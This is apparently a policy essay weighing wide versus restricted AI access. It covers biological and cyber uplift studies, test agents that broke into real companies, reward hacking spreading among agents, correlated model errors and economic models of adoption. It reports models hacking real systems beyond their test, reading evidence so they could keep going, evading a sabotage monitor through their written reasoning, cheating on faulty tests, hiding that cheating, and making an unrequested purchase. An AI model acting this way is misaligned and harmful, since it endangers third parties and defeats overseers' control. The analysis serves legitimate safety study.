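A contagious pathogen needs only one release to cause a pandemic, so the risk from bioterrorism depends on the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. Most cyberattacks harm one organisation at a time. If 1,000 hackers each have a 1% chance of success, about ten organisations suffer, and defences that are ten times better reduce this to about one. If 1,000 would-be bioterrorists had the same 1% chance each, the same improvement would still leave a 63% chance of a pandemic. Good but imperfect defences therefore help much more against hackers.

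Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that society can defend itself against biological attacks without strong controls on AI, because an attacker must complete several more steps after reading the instructions. They want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and governments to track access to dangerous materials. They also suggest using AI to identify the riskiest new compounds, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous ones to find gaps in defenses. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use chatbots.

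In Anthropic's July reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using "widely available materials". He thinks defence would take years, and points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get Covid vaccines into use quickly, as evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Amodei partly because most of their measures would stop an attacker before an outbreak, while Amodei describes what happens if an attacker gets past them. But they also disagree about whether obtaining the materials is a real obstacle. If an attacker must buy something that only a few suppliers sell, those suppliers can stop nearly everyone, but there is no convenient place to check buyers if ordinary laboratory goods are enough.

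The evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Reflection AI tested in simulation whether models could get DNA orders past screening software, and the best model, Kimi K3, scored an average of 46.2%. No one ordered any DNA, and commercial suppliers may use better software. Still, the result supports the worry that one model could help an attacker get past several checks.

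### Trials with novices

Testing AI on real weapons work could break treaties and national security laws, so researchers mostly use harmless tasks of similar difficulty. They compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI helps beginners. One of the organisers explains why they ran it in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner do laboratory work.

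In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They had no teacher or written procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks.

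The AI group did better in some respects. In that group, 68.8% successfully grew cells, against 55.3% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. More of them also reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a huge effect is unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

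AI helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so the safeguards on closed models did not protect much in mid-2025.

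Many people attribute the gap between the two trials to "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But part of the gap seems to come from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often been wrong, for instance about which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

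That makes the reassuring result less reliable as a guide to current systems, because models improve from year to year while novices' manual skills do not. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works on biological threats and has good reason to look for them. But the British government's AI Security Institute also found substantial effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus.

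Earlier trials mostly found that AI models gave people little help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies with human participants since 2023, and the two from 2024 that it describes in most detail found no significant effect. A later trial reported that the stronger of two models helped more, with Claude Opus 4 multiplying people's performance by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The trials differ too much to show a clear trend when compared with one another.

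Reflection AI compared ten people using Beam with ten using Kimi K3. The participants had no scientific education and were given five hours to plan how to recreate a virus that once caused a pandemic. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. A trial of this size cannot measure the probability that matters most in estimating the risk of misuse, which is each attacker's chance of success. If that chance were 1%, a trial with ten participants would have no successes about 90% of the time, and one with 77 would have none 46% of the time.

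Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. However, its study had no group with only the internet, so it could not measure how much either model helped. Reflection AI also treats the score of 56 as an outlier, which is normal in statistics but odd in a study of terrorism, because if a million people download a model, the unusually successful ones are the people to worry about. The plan might well have failed in a laboratory, and the person may have been lucky or clever, but researchers could find out with a larger trial.

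Better laboratory results would not lead directly to more attacks, since most people who can make a virus don't want to hurt anyone. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is only a judgement, but it suggests that they also think obstacles other than laboratory skill matter.

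### Experts and open models

Trained people may gain more from AI than novices in absolute terms, though novices get most of the attention. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can run specialised biological design tools for people who could not use them before, and let experts test far more designs. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (see Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the conversations, which it could not have done if the scientists had been running an open model.

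How much they would have lost by switching depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology questions before publishing it in August 2025. As Zhang reports, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk but still published the model.

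Open models also vary in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to each of its 13 models. Beam refused 64.6% of them, and ten others refused 35.9% or fewer. Refusals deter only casual misuse, since users can remove them. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. It adds that the models tested by the AI Security Institute still struggled to complete one common genetic design task from start to finish.

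### Hacking ability and real attacks

The evidence on hacking is more direct, since researchers can build a network and let a model attack it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected defenders. The review separates finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to break in.

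Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal, partly because they looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

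Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose 142% above 2025 levels in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a program that had already been checked heavily, including with several AI tools.

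Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and apparently they could already use public models for much of that work. Exploits are more useful to attackers, though defenders also write them to confirm that a flaw is real. Confirming flaws this way is probably one reason Mythos raised fewer false alarms. Keeping Mythos private therefore mostly withheld the ability to write exploits, which favours attackers. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

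Only one of the tests that Epoch AI combined, in which models write rules for detecting intruders, is explicitly about defence. Models could therefore be improving as quickly at defence as at attack, and few people would notice.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos took over one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so. The reporter Tom Quinn points out that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. That uncertainty is less reassuring for a school or a small-town council, whose systems may not be well defended. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

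Real attacks are harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe a criminal who relied heavily on Claude to write malware, and malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour during an attack. They also cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year, but they think AI contributed little to it, and some of the recorded growth may come from better detection. So far, AI has mainly made familiar methods faster and easier to repeat, though it has probably also led some people to attempt attacks they would not have tried without it. Defenders have had successes too. In 2025, a Google AI agent reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

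### Results that would favour wide access

Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Testing a model by itself cannot do this, because the answer depends on what people on both sides do with it. Researchers could instead have teams attack and defend copies of a small hospital's network, and vary which side has the model. Suppose the attacks succeeded this often:

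| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without the model | 20% | 5% |
| Attackers with the model | 50% | 15% |

With these invented results, wide access would be better than no access, because attacks succeed 15% of the time when both sides have the model and 20% when neither does. Giving the model only to defenders would be better still, until attackers could get an equivalent. If attacks succeeded 30% of the time when both sides had the model, wide access would be harmful even though it helped the defenders. The defending teams should resemble a hospital's usual staff, because engineers as skilled as Mozilla's could get good results with any tool.

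Data from outside the laboratory could then confirm or overturn the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor, became public in November 2026. If schools and hospitals suffer fewer successful attacks over the following year than expected from earlier trends, and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, supporters of wide access will have a much stronger case. If only large technology companies become safer, attackers may have moved to weaker targets.

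For biology, favourable results would include AI-assisted screening that reliably catches orders designed with the same AI, and vaccines that reach most people within weeks. Trusted experts could also try to get past the existing checks with the best open model, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but a few dozen failed attempts would not prove much. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 attackers succeeds at around 10%, each one's chance must be about one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take some 30,000 failures in a row, which is more trials than anyone will run. A convincing case for spreading such a model would therefore have to show that almost nobody can complete some particular step, such as obtaining the materials, however good their instructions are.

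## Faulty and misaligned systems: whether wide use exposes faults or multiplies them

An AI system can do serious harm even if nobody wants it to. Supporters of wide access argue that spreading imperfect systems makes them safer over time, because millions of users find faults that laboratory tests miss. Opponents reply that wide use repeats each fault millions of times. They add that people who connect a flawed system to email, bank accounts or machinery give it more ways to do damage.

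Wide use can both expose a fault and multiply it. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while the first 300,000 real conversations have a 95% chance of including it. If the chatbot then holds ten million conversations a day, it gives the dangerous answer about 100 times a day until somebody fixes it. So a fairly small number of users is enough to expose the fault, but only if one of them recognises the answer as dangerous and reports it. Wider use after that mostly repeats the fault.

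### What tests miss

Bengio and colleagues describe several faults that standard tests missed. When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Users aren't the only people who can find such faults, since researchers discovered the warm models' errors by devising a better test.

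Most tests also don't check whether a model gets an easy question right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, these five passed only 85.8% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

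If errors were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Testers can easily find an error like that, though it also affects nearly everyone who asks the question. They are more likely to miss an error that appears only on some tries, because they may see three correct answers and approve the model. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that varied between tries.

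The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. Individual human volunteers also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the questions they tried, so a hospital that replaces a tired clerk with a good model may well see fewer errors.

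### Where people deploy a system

The number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a fault can do. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of a system, and these features also matter for ordinary malfunctions. *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, such as a power grid. *Access* means the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are the actions it may take, such as running code or making payments. A single faulty agent that can switch off parts of a power grid could black out a city, and so do more damage than a chatbot that gives bad recipes to ten million people.

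*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same point by comparing two military uses of AI. An army that uses a model only to transcribe old documents takes far less risk than one that uses it to select targets. The playbook advises organisations to give a system only the access and permissions its task requires. It would also rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

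This advice is practical because people can follow it without knowing exactly what a model can do. Researchers disagree about which abilities would make loss of control possible, but an office manager can decide today whether an agent needs the company's credit card. OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first. It could not have made that mistake without a means of payment.

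Limits like these also make agents less useful, so companies in a hurry will be tempted to loosen them. And a limit protects people only if it works, as several developers learned from failures in 2026.

### Tests that reached real systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, and they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

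In all three, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and getting into a database.
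- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the target was real.

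In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Axios reports that Meta said one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the same of Gemini.

At first, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reason to think that everything around them was simulated. It changed its assessment in September. Its researchers had shown copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually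 carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively. These rates would probably be lower in practice, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

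While training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried some exercises that reward a model for giving up on an impossible task. It left them out of the final version, partly because employees found the model much more usable without them. Anthropic now considers that a mistake, and the omission probably contributed to the fault. This is a problem for the expectation that users will make AI safer, because the employees could easily tell when a model was annoying but couldn't report a danger they hadn't encountered.

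### Who noticed

The incidents give some support to the claim that use exposes faults. Contact with the real internet revealed behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed, and the company has since added tests for it. But ordinary users had nothing to do with the discovery. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face detected the OpenAI intrusion itself, according to the AI Incident Database. Anthropic found its own cases by searching stored records, and began looking only after OpenAI had gone public. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

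Having records and a reason to search them therefore did more to expose the fault than a large number of users would have. Nobody has such records for every copy of an open-weight model, so a fault in the model could appear in thousands of places without anyone connecting the cases.

The incidents also show how wide use could multiply a fault. In six of the 141,006 test runs, AI systems broke into real organisations, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43 such cases. But few customers ask an AI system to attack anything, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

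However, a company could record everything its agents do and still overlook an attack if it relies on the agents' own explanations. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the record of the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had described everything as simulated in its written reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

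### Faults that pass between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, so a fault in one can affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to write code just to pass the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

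Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% at the end.

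The channels that spread a bad example can also spread a correction, but warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning because the record showed that the cheat had already passed.

These results may not apply to all agents. About 80% of those in the study ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Still, a company that tested the OpenAI model only by itself would have badly underestimated the risk of cheating.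 That risk comes from agents sharing their work, even within a single firm, rather than from the number of people using separate chatbots.

### When everything fails at once

Systems can also fail together without communicating, because they run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use separate AI systems to manage their beds and medicines, and each system has a 1% chance of failing during the next flu epidemic. About ten hospitals will probably lose their systems, and the others can take some of their patients. If all 1,000 share one system, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all fail together. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but if the shared system fails, there may be no working hospital to send patients to.

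The table shows what happens with different numbers of independent systems if emergency teams can cope with up to 50 failed hospitals at a time.

| Independent systems | Hospitals on each | Chance that emergency teams cannot cope | Average number of hospitals without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 250 | 3.9% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

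Going from one system to four hardly helps, because the failure of any one of the four still overwhelms the emergency teams. With 20 systems, it takes two failures at once to overwhelm them.

A shared system has advantages too. Its developer can spend more on safety than 1,000 separate suppliers could, and one repair protects every hospital. If this made the shared system 20 times more reliable, the average number of hospitals without help would fall to about 0.5, lower than with 20 ordinary systems. But a government might reasonably prefer the 20 systems, since a health service may never recover from losing every hospital at once. A faulty update to the shared system would also reach every hospital as quickly as a repair would.

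Today's AI market looks more like the hospitals with a few systems than the ones with many. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a "monoculture", in which one model's subtle flaws appear wherever it is used. They also warn of cascading failures, in which agents in connected systems such as financial markets react to one another's mistakes. Tests of a single model cannot predict either problem, because both depend on how many organisations use the model and how their systems connect.

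Buying AI systems from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together.

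Copies of one model are even less independent. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. A hospital that asks ten copies of a model to check a diagnosis may therefore get little more than one opinion.

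The forecasting results probably exaggerate the problem, because good forecasters who have never met will all be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. Using different suppliers also protects hospitals against some shared failures, such as an outage at one company or a faulty update, but much less against a misleading scan that would fool every good model.

### Which faults people can learn from

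People can learn from a fault only if they notice it, trace it to the system and repair every copy before it does too much damage. These conditions are easy to meet when a chatbot invents a train timetable. Passengers complain the same day, the developer can fix the chatbot for everyone, and the people who missed their trains can take later ones. Wide use is probably a good way to find and fix faults like this, at least if the model is closed.

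Other faults are common but hard to see. Suppose an AI system that advises on treatment raises the death rate among certain patients from 5% to 5.5%. A hospital with 200 such patients a year would have 11 deaths instead of 10, and no doctor would suspect the software. Across 1,000 hospitals, that is 1,000 extra deaths a year. Researchers could detect the increase by pooling these hospitals' records and comparing them with records from hospitals that didn't use the system. Without such records, expanding to another 1,000 hospitals would cause more deaths without revealing the fault. Economic models of learning from use can help decide how fast to expand, but only if using the system produces information.

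Attempts to correct a fault can also hide it. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers penalised models for reasoning that revealed cheating. The models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Users would see fewer suspicious explanations and might think the developer had solved the problem. Similarly, if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its good record is weak evidence of what it will do with more access.

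Loss of control is the hardest case, since people might have no chance to apply what they learned. Bengio and colleagues think today's systems cannot cause it, and experts disagree about whether future ones could. Detailed accounts of how it would happen are rare, even in the research literature. Apollo Research found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate the damage.

Apollo Research distinguishes three kinds of failure: small deviations, such as an agent deleting a database; losses of control that people could still contain, though with great difficulty; and permanent losses of control, such as human extinction. If small failures usually come before large ones of the same kind, wide use of today's weaker systems could give useful warning. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots", and its newer models' better results suggest that it has learned something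 from them. But those models still did severe harm in almost a third of the simulated runs. They did so only after concluding that the situation was fake, so the test can't show how they would act in a real one. A much more capable system might also fail in ways that no weaker system has.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could also lose control gradually, without any disaster, by handing over more and more decisions. They don't think delegation alone has to lead to this, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. Wide use can weaken that ability if hospitals no longer have staff who can work without the system, and it can make a general halt harder to organise. An organisation can test whether it can still work without the system by switching the system off for a day while nothing is wrong.

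A health ministry could therefore reasonably let every clinic use a chatbot to draft letters, collect reports of its mistakes and keep it away from anything that controls a patient's treatment. But the ministry will learn little from mistakes in letters about whether an agent can safely set drug doses. Before giving an agent that job, the ministry would need to try it in a few hospitals, with a nurse checking every dose and a different system ready to take over.

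## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown

A ministry that tries an AI system in a few hospitals must still decide how many to include, how long to watch them and when to extend the system to the rest. Economists have modeled this choice in several ways, and their recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful. A country can gain by waiting if harms become apparent with time, but it learns nothing by waiting if they become apparent only through use.

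### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, such as healthcare, banking and education. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology could turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage from then on, and some cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less with them.

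| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Probability that a disaster is possible | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is possible | 5% (after 20 years on average) |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth of the old and new technology | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |
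| ρ | Discount rate, by which later gains and losses count for less | 4% |

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology. The sector should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gN)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη, which starts at 0.5%, is the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which is all the output the sector would have produced with the old technology plus the amount by which all future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

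Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is possible, so μ falls while the new technology pulls further ahead. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most exposed ones last. If all of them switched at once and the disaster came, half would be stuck. With the values above, the rule gives these paths:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is possible | Sectors using the new technology if it grows by 2.6% | If it grows by 3.8% |
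|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier because it overtakes the old one sooner. After about 20 years, though, it should spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Suppose a trapped sector loses 1 in the first year. If the loss grows by 2.6% a year, its total future losses are worth about 71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, they are worth 500. Delay also sacrifices a relatively smaller share of the faster technology's benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

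That calculation depends on sectors staying trapped for centuries. If they could escape after 20 years, the losses would be worth about 17 and 20, and most of the reason for extra caution would disappear. The case for extra caution also requires the damage to grow with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if the damage stays constant, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman think AI's dangers mostly grow with its capabilities, since a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is plausible for misuse, but less so for ordinary mistakes, which better models may make less often.

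So the figures of 40 and 60 years aren't a timetable for AI, but the argument for starting with the least exposed sectors doesn't depend on them. Companies left to themselves may not follow that order, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform might profit from disinformation that ruins an election, and would then adopt AI early in a sector where society should adopt it late. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use in each sector according to its danger there. If that is too complicated, a government could let low-risk sectors decide for themselves when to adopt AI and bar the others from using it until a set date.

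### If only use reveals the danger

In that model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Developers often assume instead that people learn faster when the technology is in use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn".

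In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) works out what follows if Altman is right. He calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and thinks it works well for drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, chatbots may discourage students by making essays a poor test of what they know, but over several years they may also give students new ways to learn. A lab study might detect only the first effect.

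In Gans's model, a government chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of full use, so 30% use gives a 30% chance. Wider early use therefore has the added benefit of helping the government decide what to do later. If the government can withdraw the technology, this benefit always strengthens the case for early adoption, and can even justify adopting something that will probably do more harm than good in the first period.

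If the government cannot withdraw the technology, the effect depends on its initial beliefs. A government that would have adopted the technology at once should hold back somewhat, because bad news may come too late to act on. One that would never have adopted it may find a limited trial worthwhile.

### A worked example

Suppose full use of an AI system yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 8 per period. Full use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6 per period on average, so a government that could learn nothing more about the harm should never adopt the system.

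Now suppose that a trial in the first period, at a fraction s of full use, reveals the truth. The trial costs 0.6s on average. In the second period, the government stops using the system if it is harmful and uses it fully if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 on average. The total is

0.8 − 0.6s,

which is positive at any scale. Even full use in the first period, a bad bet by itself, is worth 0.2 overall.

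Stopping may not end the harm, however. If the damage from the first period happens again in the second even though nobody uses the system any more, that costs another 0.2 × 8s = 1.6s. The total is then

0.8 − 2.2s,

which is positive only if the trial covers less than about 36% of full use.

| Scale of the trial | Harm stops when use stops | First-period harm recurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
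| 10% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 36% | 0.58 | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −1.40 |

If waiting alone reveals whether the technology is harmful, the government should wait. It then gets the full 0.8 without a trial, more than any figure in the table. But waiting also gives up a period of benefits, so if the chance of harm were below 12.5%, or 6.25% where harm recurs, immediate full use would be worth more.

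### How large a trial has to be

A tiny trial may reveal little, even though it appears to lose almost nothing in the table. In Gans's model, a trial at half scale has only a 50% chance of detecting a harmful system. If it finds nothing, there is still an 11% chance that the system is harmful, and full use in the second period is barely worthwhile. With the numbers above, the half-scale trial loses 0.2 on average, while full use at once gains 0.2. Any trial below 75% of full use is worse than never using the system, and if the government cannot reverse adoption, it should not adopt the system at all.

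Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials are more informative than this. They suppose that a trial of some size is sure to reveal a system's risks, and that smaller trials are less likely to. For instance, a trial a quarter of that size might have a 50% chance, and one a hundredth of that size a 10% chance. If that size is the whole population, the best trial in the worked example covers 44% of people and is worth 0.27. If it is only 1% of the population, the government should try the system on exactly that 1%, which is worth 0.79.

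The case for wide early use depends on how many users it takes to notice the harm. For harms that users cannot see, such as a slightly higher death rate, better records can replace a larger trial. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. This is more cautious than the all-or-nothing results of Gans's own model.

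Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a government might have to insist on a trial. A developer who is sure that its product is safe expects to pay little compensation, so the threat of liability hardly slows it down. Officials could correct for this with a higher tax if they knew what the developer believed, but developers have reason to pretend to be worried if that lowers their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage rule, in which the regulator first decides whether a product needs a limited trial and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

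They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's selective release of Mythos, as a trial of this kind. It is only a partial example, because the partners' experience revealed a lot about what Mythos could do for careful users but much less about what criminals would do with it.

### What people must be able to reverse

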